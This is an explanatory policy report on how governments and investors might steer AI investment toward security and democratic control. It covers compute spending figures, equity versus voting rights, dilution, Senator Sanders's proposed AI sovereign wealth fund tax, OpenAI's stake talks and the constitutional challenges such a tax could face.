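# Instruments for directing public and private AI investment toward security and democratic control

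## Who pays for AI, and what does paying for it let them decide?

Governments, state-owned funds and private investors can use money, or rules about money, to influence how companies develop artificial intelligence. They can buy shares in AI companies, lend to them, attach conditions to subsidies, restrict who may invest in whom, build their own computing centres, or press a company's managers as shareholders. Some proponents of these instruments want to keep advanced AI away from thieves and hostile states. Others want the public to have a say in a technology that a few companies now control. How far an instrument serves either aim depends on what it entitles its holder to decide, which depends a good deal on who else is paying and on what terms.

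### Where the money comes from

Most of the money buys compute, meaning the chips that companies use to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, puts large American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at about $420 billion in 2025. It gives projections for 2026 of more than $1 trillion worldwide and close to $600 billion in the United States.

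A handful of companies do most of this spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the 2026 plans of Amazon ($220 billion), Google's parent Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion), Meta (up to $145 billion) and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI (up to $88 billion). The total, $828 billion, exceeds the projection for the whole United States because it covers everything these companies build, AI or not. For instance, Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, attributes only $51.1 billion of that to its cloud-computing arm. The research firm TrendForce counts nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, and arrives at $957 billion for 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

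Until recently the big companies paid for nearly all of this from their own profits, so they did not need permission from outside financiers. That is changing. Of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total, only Microsoft earned enough cash from its operations in the third quarter of 2026 to cover its capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion of cash left after capital spending in the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier.

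The big technology companies now borrow to help pay for AI. They issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Eufinger and Sakasai put that at over three times the average of the previous five years, and estimate that AI now accounts for roughly 30% of net new dollar bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings. *The economics of the AI boom*, a personal research page, gives a rough split for 2026 of 60% company cash, 22% bonds, and 18% private credit and separate financing vehicles, whereas cash covered essentially everything as late as 2023. These shares are one author's estimate, but the shift toward borrowing is consistent with the other evidence.

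Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks, on terms that lender and borrower negotiate directly. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) found in *Financing the AI boom* that such loans to AI-related companies, broadly defined to include cloud and "big data" firms, had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion.

Younger companies, including most of the specialist AI laboratories, raise money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in businesses not yet listed on a stock exchange. AI start-ups took $102 billion of the $159 billion these investors put in worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the data firm Crunchbase in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The share is higher in the United States, where *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez,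 2026) puts it at 82.7% of $515.8 billion over the first nine months. Much of the money goes to very few companies. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that ten deals took $105 billion of the second quarter's $227.4 billion. These sums cannot simply be added to the infrastructure totals, because a start-up that raises a billion dollars may spend much of it renting data centres that Amazon or Microsoft has already counted.

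State money is harder to add up, because states provide it through share purchases, loans, land, tax relief and government orders as well as cash. Sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), especially those of the Gulf states, buy into AI companies and data centres. The Chinese government has backed AI companies through venture funds for more than a decade. The US government holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Britain launched a £500 million AI fund in 2026.

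Ordinary savers are also invested in AI, mostly without having chosen to be. A group of technology companies that includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet makes up more than 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so anyone whose pension tracks that index already owns a small part of the AI build-out. They will also own small stakes in the AI laboratories once those list their shares and enter the index.

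### A claim on profits and a right to decide

An equity stake is a share of a company's ownership. Governance rights are what an owner may decide or block. A stake doesn't necessarily bring governance rights, though people often talk as if it does. An invented company illustrates how large the difference can be.

Suppose a company called Bramble trains AI models and has ten million ordinary shares, each carrying one vote and an equal part of any profit Bramble pays out. An investor with a million shares gets 10% of those profits and 10% of the votes. Shareholders elect the directors and approve a few large matters, such as a sale of the company, but they do not vote on whether to release a new model or how to guard it. Managers make those decisions, and the directors supervise them.

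Now suppose that Bramble has two classes of share. The founders hold two million shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds eight million with one vote each. There are 28 million votes in all:

- The founders have 20% of the profits and 20/28 of the votes, or 71%. Unless some agreement reserves seats for others, they choose the whole board.
- The investor with a million shares still has 10% of the profits, but 1/28 of the votes, or 3.6%.
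- If that investor's shares are non-voting, the claim on profits stays at 10% and the votes fall to zero.

The size of a stake doesn't show how much control it gives the investor, and proposals for public ownership of AI differ on how much control governments would get. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) suggests that governments hold small non-voting stakes, or warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill before Congress, would give a public fund half of certain AI companies, along with votes and board seats.

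An investor can also bargain for rights that depend little on the size of its holding, such as a board seat or a veto. If Bramble has seven directors, the investor's nominee has one vote in seven, sees the accounts and learns of plans early. In most countries, though, company law requires that director to act for Bramble rather than for the investor. A veto, written into a contract or attached to a special share, covers named decisions such as selling the company or moving its models abroad. It only lets the holder block decisions, so a holder who thinks Bramble should spend more on security can't use it to make the company do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese state investments in AI companies often carry decision-making rights of some kind.

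Lenders have no votes and no share of the profits. Bramble must repay them with interest and keep to agreed terms, called covenants, such as not borrowing more elsewhere or not letting its cash fall below a set level. If the loan is secured on Bramble's chips, the lender can seize them when Bramble fails to pay. Lenders therefore have little influence while Bramble is doing well, but can become the most powerful party if it gets into financial trouble.

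The limited evidence suggests that lenders do not use this position to ask AI companies for anything unusual. Aldasoro and colleagues compared private loans to AI-related companies with those to other borrowers. The AI loans were larger, averaging $169 million against $90 million, but lenders took collateral about as often (46% against 48%), lent for about as long (4.7 years against 4.8) and charged nearly the same margin over the benchmark interest rate (6.2 percentage points against 6.1). The comparison did not cover the wording of covenants, so some lenders may still require borrowers to keep their models secure.

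A company can also use a data centre without owning most of it. In a common arrangement described by the BIS, a separate company builds the data centre with money from outside investors and lenders, while the technology company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease on the capacity. Meta is doing something similar in Louisiana and Texas, where, according to Fitzgerald, it has committed to provide 20% of an expected $41 billion and will then rent the buildings. A government that bought the other 80% would own most of the two data centres but have no say over the models inside them unless the lease gave it one.

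### Security goals and democratic control goals

People who want to direct AI investment have different goals, and it helps to distinguish security from democratic control. The security goals are to prevent theft, misuse, catastrophic accidents and hostile military use of AI, and to keep its supply out of an adversary's control. The democratic control goals are to make decisions about AI answerable to the public, through law, elections, oversight or ownership, and to prevent a company or a government's executive branch from capturing it.

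One measure can often help with both security and democratic control. Independent testing of a model before release may catch a dangerous flaw, and it also gives the public evidence for judging the company. But suppose the government takes a veto over who may use Bramble's most capable model, to keep it from foreign armies, and the defence ministry exercises that veto in secret. The model may well be safer from foreign armies, but a minister could also refuse it to a newspaper, or to a city that the opposition governs, and nobody outside would learn why. Publishing the reasons and letting auditors in would ease that problem but weaken security somewhat, because every extra person with access is another route for theft and an adversary may learn from the published reasons what the model can do.

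Kalash wants public stakes to sit in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, with votes capped or suspended and no special power for the government to direct what models produce. This is partly because he worries that a state with money in an AI company may investigate it less vigorously. His design would make political interference harder, but it would also leave a security ministry with only ordinary law to use in an emergency, and that law may not be adequate.

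### How the instruments act

The instruments work in five ways.

| Way of acting | Instruments | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | Direct shareholdings; a public wealth fund, which would hold shares for all citizens and pay them part of the returns; a strategic investment fund, through which a state builds up an industry as well as seeking a profit | Whatever rights come with the shares, from nothing to full control |
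| Attaching conditions | Conditionality: terms that a company must meet to get or keep public money, land, permits or contracts | Anything in the agreement, for as long as the company needs what the state provides |
| Forbidding | Inbound screening of foreign investors (in the United States by a committee, CFIUS); outbound rules on what a country's own investors may fund abroad; golden shares, which carry a veto whatever the size of the holding | Whether a named transaction or decision may go ahead |
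| Building | Public AI: computing power, data or models with public funding, public accountability and broad access | How the public system works and who may use it |
| Persuading | Stewardship: investors' use of votes, meetings and public statements | Usually nothing directly; the managers may listen |

The instruments differ most in whose consent they need. A company can turn down a subsidy and its conditions, and a company with plenty of cash often will. It can't turn down a screening law, but such a law only stops things. The state can build its own AI capacity without any AI company's agreement, but this leaves private companies as they were, apart from any competition it creates. The categories also overlap. Kalash proposes that, in return for public energy, chips or contracts, the state ask not only for shares but also for benefits such as cheap computing time for universities or safety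 testing of models. Those further demands are a form of conditionality, even when the same deal includes a shareholding.

### What a small sum can move

Sums the size of Britain's £500 million fund, about $675 million, have a negligible effect on how much AI the world builds, or how fast. The fund equals 0.11% of the roughly $600 billion of American AI investment in 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter by Fitzgerald's count, or about $95 million an hour, so the fund would cover about seven hours of their spending.

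These sums matter more to a small company. An investor who puts $20 million into a start-up worth $80 million beforehand owns a fifth of it, and $675 million would pay for 33 such deals. The state's influence then depends on whether private investors would have supplied the money anyway. If Bramble needs $100 million and private investors would supply all of it, the state's $20 million only displaces $20 million of theirs. Bramble builds what it would have built without the state and has little reason to accept awkward terms that no other investor asks for. If private investors will go no higher than $80 million, the state's $20 million decides whether the project happens, and the state can set conditions.

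Public money might also attract private money. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, among Chinese AI companies with both government and private venture funding, 71% had received the government money first. This is equally consistent with state backing reassuring private investors and with officials picking companies that private funds were about to back. The figure also excludes companies that took state money and never attracted private funding.

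The power of a veto does not depend on the size of the investment. A golden share that costs a pound can let a state block a sale worth billions, because the veto comes from law or from an agreement the state negotiated at the right moment.

Investment figures also don't show who controls scarce resources. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The delay shifted more than seven times the amount in the British fund. Aldasoro and colleagues list the availability of electricity among the particular risks of data-centre projects. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, argues more generally, but without data, that power over AI comes from controlling infrastructure and supply chains as well as from ownership. A government that grants grid connections,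 land or permits may therefore have more bargaining power through them than through its investment fund, provided that the company can't get the same things as quickly elsewhere.

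## How could the public come to own part of the AI companies?

A government can acquire shares in an AI company by taking them as a tax, accepting them as a gift or buying them. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has introduced a bill that would take half of every large AI company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has discussed giving the US government 5% of itself. Buying is the most familiar route, and is how the government got about a tenth of Intel. The routes differ mainly in who gives something up so that the public can have its stake.

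### What a new shareholder costs the old ones

A company that gives shares to a public fund usually issues new ones, so existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of the company. Investors call this dilution. If the company has N shares and issues x new ones to the fund, the fund owns x/(N + x) of the company. To give the fund a fraction s, the company must therefore issue s/(1 − s) new shares for each existing one.

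Suppose that Bramble, the invented company with ten million shares, is worth $10 billion. To give a fund a 50% stake, it must issue ten million new shares, or 100% of the existing number. (Five million would give the fund only a third of the company.) A 5% stake requires about 526,000 new shares, or 5.3%. An investor who owned 10% of Bramble would own 5% after the larger issue and 9.5% after the smaller one. Bramble would still be worth $10 billion, so the existing shareholders would together lose $5 billion in the first case and $500 million in the second.

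If the government pays a fair price for new shares, the old shareholders lose nothing, because they own a smaller fraction of a more valuable company. Taxpayers provide the money and get shares of equal value. The table applies this to OpenAI, using the $852 billion valuation from the company's latest funding round, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

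| Route | Who gives something up | For 5% | For half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax payable in new shares | Existing shareholders, whether or not they agree | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Donation of new shares | Existing shareholders, if the company agrees | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Purchase of new shares | Taxpayers, who pay the company | $44.8 billion | $852 billion |
| Purchase of existing shares | Taxpayers, who pay the sellers | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |

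New shares cost more to buy than existing ones because the government's own money raises the value of the company it is buying into.

### The Sanders bill

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, or S. 4825, which Sanders published in June 2026. AI companies would pay a tax in their own shares to a fund in the Treasury, and a seven-member commission would manage the shares and vote them. A company owes the tax if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Its receipts count if they come from activities related to:

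- data centres that develop or run AI models at scale, or that exceed 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware
- chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI
- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improve
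- researching or making robots that use AI to work with some independence in commerce or industry.

This covers far more than the few laboratories people usually have in mind. A manufacturer that sells $201 million of network switches to AI data centres would owe half its shares even if it had never trained a model. A large maker of self-driving tractors probably would too. The full obligation also applies as soon as a company crosses the threshold. If Bramble is worth $3 billion and has AI sales of $195 million, its next $10 million of sales will cost its shareholders $1.5 billion. They might prefer that the company stop growing for a while, and anyone investing in a smaller company would have to allow for the chance of losing half their stake later.

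The company must pay in newly issued shares of each class, in exact proportion to its existing shares, and the bill overrides any company rule that would prevent this. This matters most where founders hold special voting shares. In the version of Bramble whose founders hold 71% of the votes through shares with ten votes each, the fund would receive as many of those shares as the founders have, and the founders' share of the votes would fall to 36%.

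Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it applies again whenever the company issues more shares. Otherwise the fund's half would shrink each time the company raised money. For every share Bramble sells to an investor, it must give another to the fund. Suppose Bramble, worth $10 billion and already half in public hands, wants to raise $1 billion. New investors know the fund will get as many shares as they do, so they pay about $450 for a share that was worth $500. The older private shareholders lose $500 million, and the fund gains it. Shares that employees receive as pay trigger the same charge, even if the company promised them years earlier. This would give AI companies a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, and a somewhat weaker reason to pay staff in cash.

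The bill would also break up companies that mix AI with other business. Within 90 days, an AI company would have to stop doing anything else, stop owning or lending to other businesses, and end joint ventures with companies outside AI. A company with another line of business could not own it or share directors or officers with it. Alphabet would have to separate its AI business from its search engine, and a chipmaker would have to separate its AI chips from its chips for cars. Only the AI business would then owe the tax.

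Break-ups of this size normally take much longer than 90 days. They would also cut AI businesses off from the profits that have paid for most of the construction so far. A former parent could lend to its old AI arm but could not hold its shares, and any shares the arm sold to others would trigger the tax. The separation rules also do not specify how a parent should divide cash and debts, so a company could try to leave the cash with the advertising business and the debts with the AI business unless Treasury regulations stopped it.

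Companies could not easily avoid the tax by moving abroad. If a foreign company takes over an American AI company that already qualifies, US tax law would treat the buyer as American if the American company's old shareholders hold more than half of the buyer, or if the buyer's management is mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its employees, pay, assets or income. A buyer with substantial business in its own country is exempt from this rule. A start-up could also move before it reached $200 million. It is unclear whether the tax would still apply, since the bill covers "any corporation or partnership" without mentioning nationality.

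A company that underpays would owe 60% of its equity instead of 50%, which means issuing 1.5 new shares for each existing one. The penalty for failing to file a return would be $1 million, which is trivial by comparison. Large buyers of AI equipment and services would have to report their suppliers to help the tax authorities find companies that don't file.

### Other taxes payable in stock

According to Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the bill builds on work by two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They argue that governments rely largely on taxes on wages, so if AI replaces many workers, revenue will fall just as more people need help, while the value of a stake in the AI companies should rise. They add that a company could no longer report large profits to its shareholders and none to the tax authorities, because the state would be one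 of the shareholders. Bearer-Friend told Reuters, in a report carried by The Financial Express, that their proposed tax would not give the government a controlling stake. Sanders adopted their method but chose a much larger share.

In an older version, the economist Dean Baker proposed replacing the corporate income tax with a government shareholding of the same percentage, currently 21%. Avi-Yonah uses Baker's idea to answer the worry that public shareholdings expose the state to losses. The state already shares in losses, since companies can use them to reduce later taxes. Unlike Baker, Sanders would keep the tax and add a public shareholding. Of each $100 that Bramble earns in taxable profit, the government would collect $21 in tax. Half of the remaining $79 would belong to the fund, bringing the public claim to $60.50.

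OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a slower approach, taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, as Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and more than half after 28. Shareholders would have time to adjust, but companies would owe the tax even in years when they lost money.

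Supporters and opponents disagree most deeply about whether the public has a prior claim to this wealth. Sanders's bill calls AI "a public resource" because developers trained their models on books, art, code and conversations that other people produced. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that the funds of Alaska and Norway hold money from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The training-data argument gives some support for taxing the laboratories, but it is a poor justification for also taxing makers of switches and cooling-equipped buildings, who didn't train models on other people's work. It also doesn't justify limiting the benefits to Americans when much of the material came from other countries. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's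 argument about lost wage taxes avoids these problems, but it depends on AI displacing workers on a large scale.

### OpenAI's offer and the White House talks

OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI. The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves it to policymakers and companies to work out where the fund would get its first assets. On its web page for the paper, OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

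In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. The conversations were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, and OpenAI wanted other laboratories to hand over similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would.

By then the White House had been publicly considering the idea for a month. President Trump surprised reporters in early June by saying that the public might become a partner in the AI companies. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that his advisers disagreed about what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign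 wealth fund. The advisers had decided nothing, and a promised meeting with the heads of the AI companies had not taken place. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, warned against any government stakes, according to Ma (2026). At the end of August, the Congressional Research Service wrote that it had found no published details as of July, and there has been no public sign of an agreement since.

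Even a willing company and a willing president could probably not arrange public ownership on their own. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, thinks the administration would likely need authority from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to route them through an affiliated body (Nolan 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*). For its stake in Intel, the administration could rely on an existing law on chipmaking subsidies. DeHaven adds that a president cannot create a sovereign wealth fund by executive order.

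OpenAI may have its own reasons for making the offer. Nolan points out that a small gift before the company lists its shares is a fairly cheap way to win political goodwill, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move". At the time, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. According to The Decoder, critics also think that a government with a stake would be more likely to rescue OpenAI if the company ran out of money. Sanders's bill forbids using his fund for rescues, though Congress could still pay for one with other money.

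These motives don't make the shares worth any less to the public, but they suggest that OpenAI would expect something in return. That makes the gift closer to a trade in which nobody has written down what OpenAI would get.

### What Anthropic has put forward

Sanders's bill names Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, among the industry leaders who support an AI wealth fund, but Anthropic's own statements are more tentative. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) listed national funds with stakes in AI as one of nine policy ideas, most of them from outside economists and policy experts. It grouped the funds with ideas for a fast-moving future with possibly dramatic job losses, and warned that the list did not necessarily represent the company's positions.

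Anthropic went further in June 2026 with its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, whose recommendations depend on how bad unemployment gets. At around 5%, Anthropic would open existing government-backed investment accounts to more people and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies, not just index funds as they do today. At around 10%, its priority is better unemployment insurance. It mentions "sovereign wealth models, and equity-sharing mechanisms" only as possible parts of a response to unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain about that case. Anthropic has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on the AI sector.

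Anthropic has proposed wider private ownership of AI shares through savings accounts and has raised a state fund as a possibility, but it has not publicly offered any of its own shares. Citing the Financial Times, Nolan reports that Trump's remarks in June surprised the company and that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the company was not discussing equity with the administration.

### Buying the shares

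Buying a stake in the AI companies would take a lot of money, though it needs no theory about what they owe the public. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made this point to Mueller, and valuations have risen since. *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) gives the company's value in May, and *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reports that it was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November. At that valuation, Britain's whole £500 million AI fund would buy less than 0.05% of the company.

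The government can pay less for shares by asking for them in return for support it already plans to give, as it did with Intel. But the large AI companies can raise money elsewhere. In June, Alphabet alone increased its planned share sales to $84.75 billion, according to The Financial Express.

Individuals can also buy shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). This is public ownership in a weak sense, because it reaches only people with money to invest. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares. A purchase by the state would spread ownership evenly, but because the state would pay full price, taxpayers would gain only if the shares later earned more than the interest on the money the government borrowed to buy them.

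### Where would the annual payment come from?

The sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would hold $7 trillion at the share prices of mid-2026 and could start by paying out 5% of that a year. This would be $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 342 million Americans. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, based on a company value of $852 billion. Paying out 5% of that stake's value each year would distribute $2.1 billion, or about $6 per American. If every company covered by the bill gave a 5% stake instead of 50%, the annual payment would be about $100 per American.

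The summary doesn't list the companies included in the $7 trillion estimate. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic came to roughly $900 billion at the time, so nearly seven-eighths of the estimate must come from chipmakers, data-centre owners and the AI divisions of larger companies. Nobody knows what those divisions would be worth as separate companies.

The bill also guarantees less than the summary suggests. Under the bill, 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs, is "authorized to be appropriated". In American budgeting, this permits Congress to spend the money but doesn't provide it, so Congress would have to pass another law to send anyone a payment. Congress could instead spend the money on health care, education or housing.

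A bigger problem is that the fund would own shares, not cash, and under the bill no payout can require it to sell them. The money would have to come from dividends, which a company must pay equally on every share of a class. If the fund's half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, they would have to pay out $700 billion in all for the fund to receive $350 billion, or 5% of its stake. The $62 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had left after a year's capital spending would cover less than a tenth of that. Chipmakers have more to spare, but the laboratories have almost nothing. To pay out 5% of a $1.5 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need $75 billion a year. Its revenue was $33.2 billion over nine months, and it has committed to $900.9 billion of infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure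 Commitments* (2026). OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Rinehart expects no dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time".

The commission could raise the cash by selling shares, which the bill does not forbid. Avi-Yonah objects that the public stake would shrink. If the fund sold a twentieth of its holdings each year, its half of each company would fall to 30% after ten years and below a quarter after fourteen. The payments could still grow if share prices rose fast enough, but the fund would lose the votes attached to the shares it sold. It would also have to find buyers for $350 billion of shares a year, nearly five times the $75 billion that SpaceX set out to raise in its listing.

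The commission could instead use its votes to press for dividends, which would leave the companies less to invest in new data centres. Or the Treasury could borrow the money and count on the shares to rise, which would amount to ordinary deficit spending by a government that also holds a large share portfolio. A fund that reinvested its earnings and paid nothing out for a decade or more would be easier to run, but it would not help people who lose their jobs before then.

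The fund and the yearly payment also depend on share prices, and AI shares fell widely in late 2026. Each 10% fall in the companies' combined value would take $700 billion from the fund and about $100 from the payment, so a 25% fall would leave $5.25 trillion and a payment of about $770. Anthropic's value instead rose from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion, which would have added about $270 billion to the fund, or $39 to each payment. On its first day of trading, the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

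The bill softens such swings a little by basing the payout on the average of the year's month-end values. If prices fell by a quarter halfway through the year and stayed there, the payment would be about $900 that year and $770 the next. But the commission would then be selling shares at the lower price to fund a payment based partly on the earlier, higher one.

If share prices fell, the fund would lose money along with the other shareholders, because it would own half the shares. The sponsor's summary maintains instead that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it could not lose its outlay, but families or hospitals that had come to rely on the fund's payments would be affected.

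### Would the Constitution allow the tax?

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill as unconstitutional. No court has ruled on a federal tax that takes half of a company, paid in its own stock, so both sides would have to argue from older cases.

Opponents could start with the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. The bill provides no compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled on a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% of it in one year. The Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept an interest in whatever the government earned from the raisins. Requiring the transfer of half of a company looks very similar.

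Defenders would reply that the raisin programme wasn't a tax. The Court has long held that taxes are not takings, and repeated this in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). The bill's drafting also helps them, because the company issues new shares and no shareholder has to surrender an old one. Opponents would answer that dilution still moves half of the value and half of the votes. They could also cite *Brushaber v. Union Pacific Railroad* (1916), which left open the possibility that a tax might be so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, though the Court has very rarely struck down a federal tax for that reason.

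If the transfer is called a tax, a different rule applies. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on income, but taxes on property itself still fall under the rule. This would be unworkable for AI companies, because California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, could owe no more than its 11% or 12% of the total, and states with no large AI company would have to supply their share of the stock.

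The bill's defenders therefore need it to be an excise, meaning a tax on an activity or a transaction, which Congress doesn't have to divide in this way. Sanders calls it an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Court upheld a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, even though Congress measured it by their income. But what a company owes under Sanders's bill depends on its entire equity. Once a company passes $200 million in AI receipts, doing more AI business doesn't change the percentage, so a judge could well conclude that the tax falls on ownership. The charge on later share issues is easier to defend, because the Court accepted a stamp tax on sales of stock as an excise in *Thomas v. United States* (1904).

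In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies, but the majority stressed that it was not ruling on taxes on holdings or net worth. The direct-tax argument is probably a greater danger to Sanders's bill than the takings argument. The best answer to the takings argument is that the bill imposes a tax, but that doesn't answer the direct-tax argument. Altman's proposed yearly tax of 2.5% of market value would face the same difficulty, perhaps more clearly. Baker's scheme might do better if companies could choose to pay their income tax in either cash or shares.

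A gift or sale of shares raises neither problem as long as the company freely consents. Its consent could be disputed if it gave up the shares while officials were deciding whether to let it release a model. *Koontz* also limited what officials may demand in exchange for a land-use permit, but whether courts would apply that limit to AI is unsettled.

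## Does a public shareholding give the public control?

The US government owns almost a tenth of Intel and has promised to vote those shares the way Intel's directors want. It also owns a single share of US Steel, which lets it stop the company from closing a mill.

### What different holdings can do

For Bramble, the invented AI company, four kinds of holding would work like this:

| Holding | What the holder can push through alone | What the holder can stop alone |
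|---|---|---|
| 5% without votes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Golden share | Nothing | Decisions that the share's terms name, such as a foreign takeover |
| Exactly half the votes | Nothing, if every other shareholder votes against it | Anything that needs shareholders' approval |
| More than half the votes | The choice of directors and most other shareholder decisions | Anything that needs shareholders' approval |

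A 5% stake with votes would give the public slightly more control than one without, because it could tip a close vote. Neither OpenAI nor the White House has published whether the 5% stake they discussed would carry votes.

Senator Sanders's bill would give the public exactly half, or 10 million of Bramble's 20 million votes. If all the other shareholders oppose the fund, the vote is a tie and the motion fails, so the fund can stop a merger but can't force one. Ties would be rare in a company with many small shareholders, because some of them don't vote. If the owners of two million shares don't vote, the fund has 10 million of 18 million votes, or 56%. Mergers and changes to a company's charter usually need a majority of all shares, including those that nobody votes, but even then the fund needs the support of only one more share. The other owners could block the fund only in a company where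 they act together, such as a start-up with two founders and a few venture funds.

A majority owner can choose the directors but may decide to leave them alone. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors, took about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion when it sold, according to Fortune (2025). The government promised to vote only on directors and major transactions. It intervened most forcefully in March 2009, when it pushed out the chief executive. At that point it was still only a lender, and General Motors was about to run out of cash.

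### The Independent Commission for Democratic AI

The bill before the U.S. Senate would give the fund's votes to a new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, but could choose only from lists that congressional leaders supply. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for the chair, a representative of labour, an expert on AI and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would do the same for the vice-chair, a manager of public investment funds and a privacy expert.

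The limit of four commissioners from any one party protects the minority party less than it seems to. The bill sets no minimum length for a list of candidates, so a leader could submit a single name, and the minority party's leaders submit no lists. A party that controlled both chambers could therefore put forward four of its own members and three sympathetic independents. A court might also strike down the lists, because the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate senior officials.

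Commissioners would serve for five years and could not own shares in AI companies. They could not have worked for one in the two years before appointment, and could not join one for five years after leaving. But the bill doesn't stagger their terms, so if the first seven took office together, their terms would end together and one president could replace them all.

The commission would manage the shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill doesn't rank these goals, and they will often conflict. A new gas-powered data centre might create 2,000 construction jobs but also a lot of pollution, and the commission could justify voting for or against it. That makes it hard for Congress or a court to show that the commission has failed in its duty. The list doesn't include protecting models from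 theft or hostile armies, though the commission could presumably count that as public safety.

Shareholders don't vote on when to release a model, so the commission would influence such decisions through the board. It must elect as many representatives as the fund's votes allow, which could range from every seat in a widely held company to none in a company whose other owners vote together. Company law would normally require these directors to act in the company's interests, but the bill lets them put the five goals ahead of the company's financial interests and protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

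Suppose Bramble's engineers find that a new model sometimes helps users break into computers, and that fixing it will take three months and cost $200 million in lost sales. An ordinary director would have to defend the delay as good for Bramble in the long run, but a director from the fund could say that public safety came first. This transfers far more power to the public than any existing American stake does.

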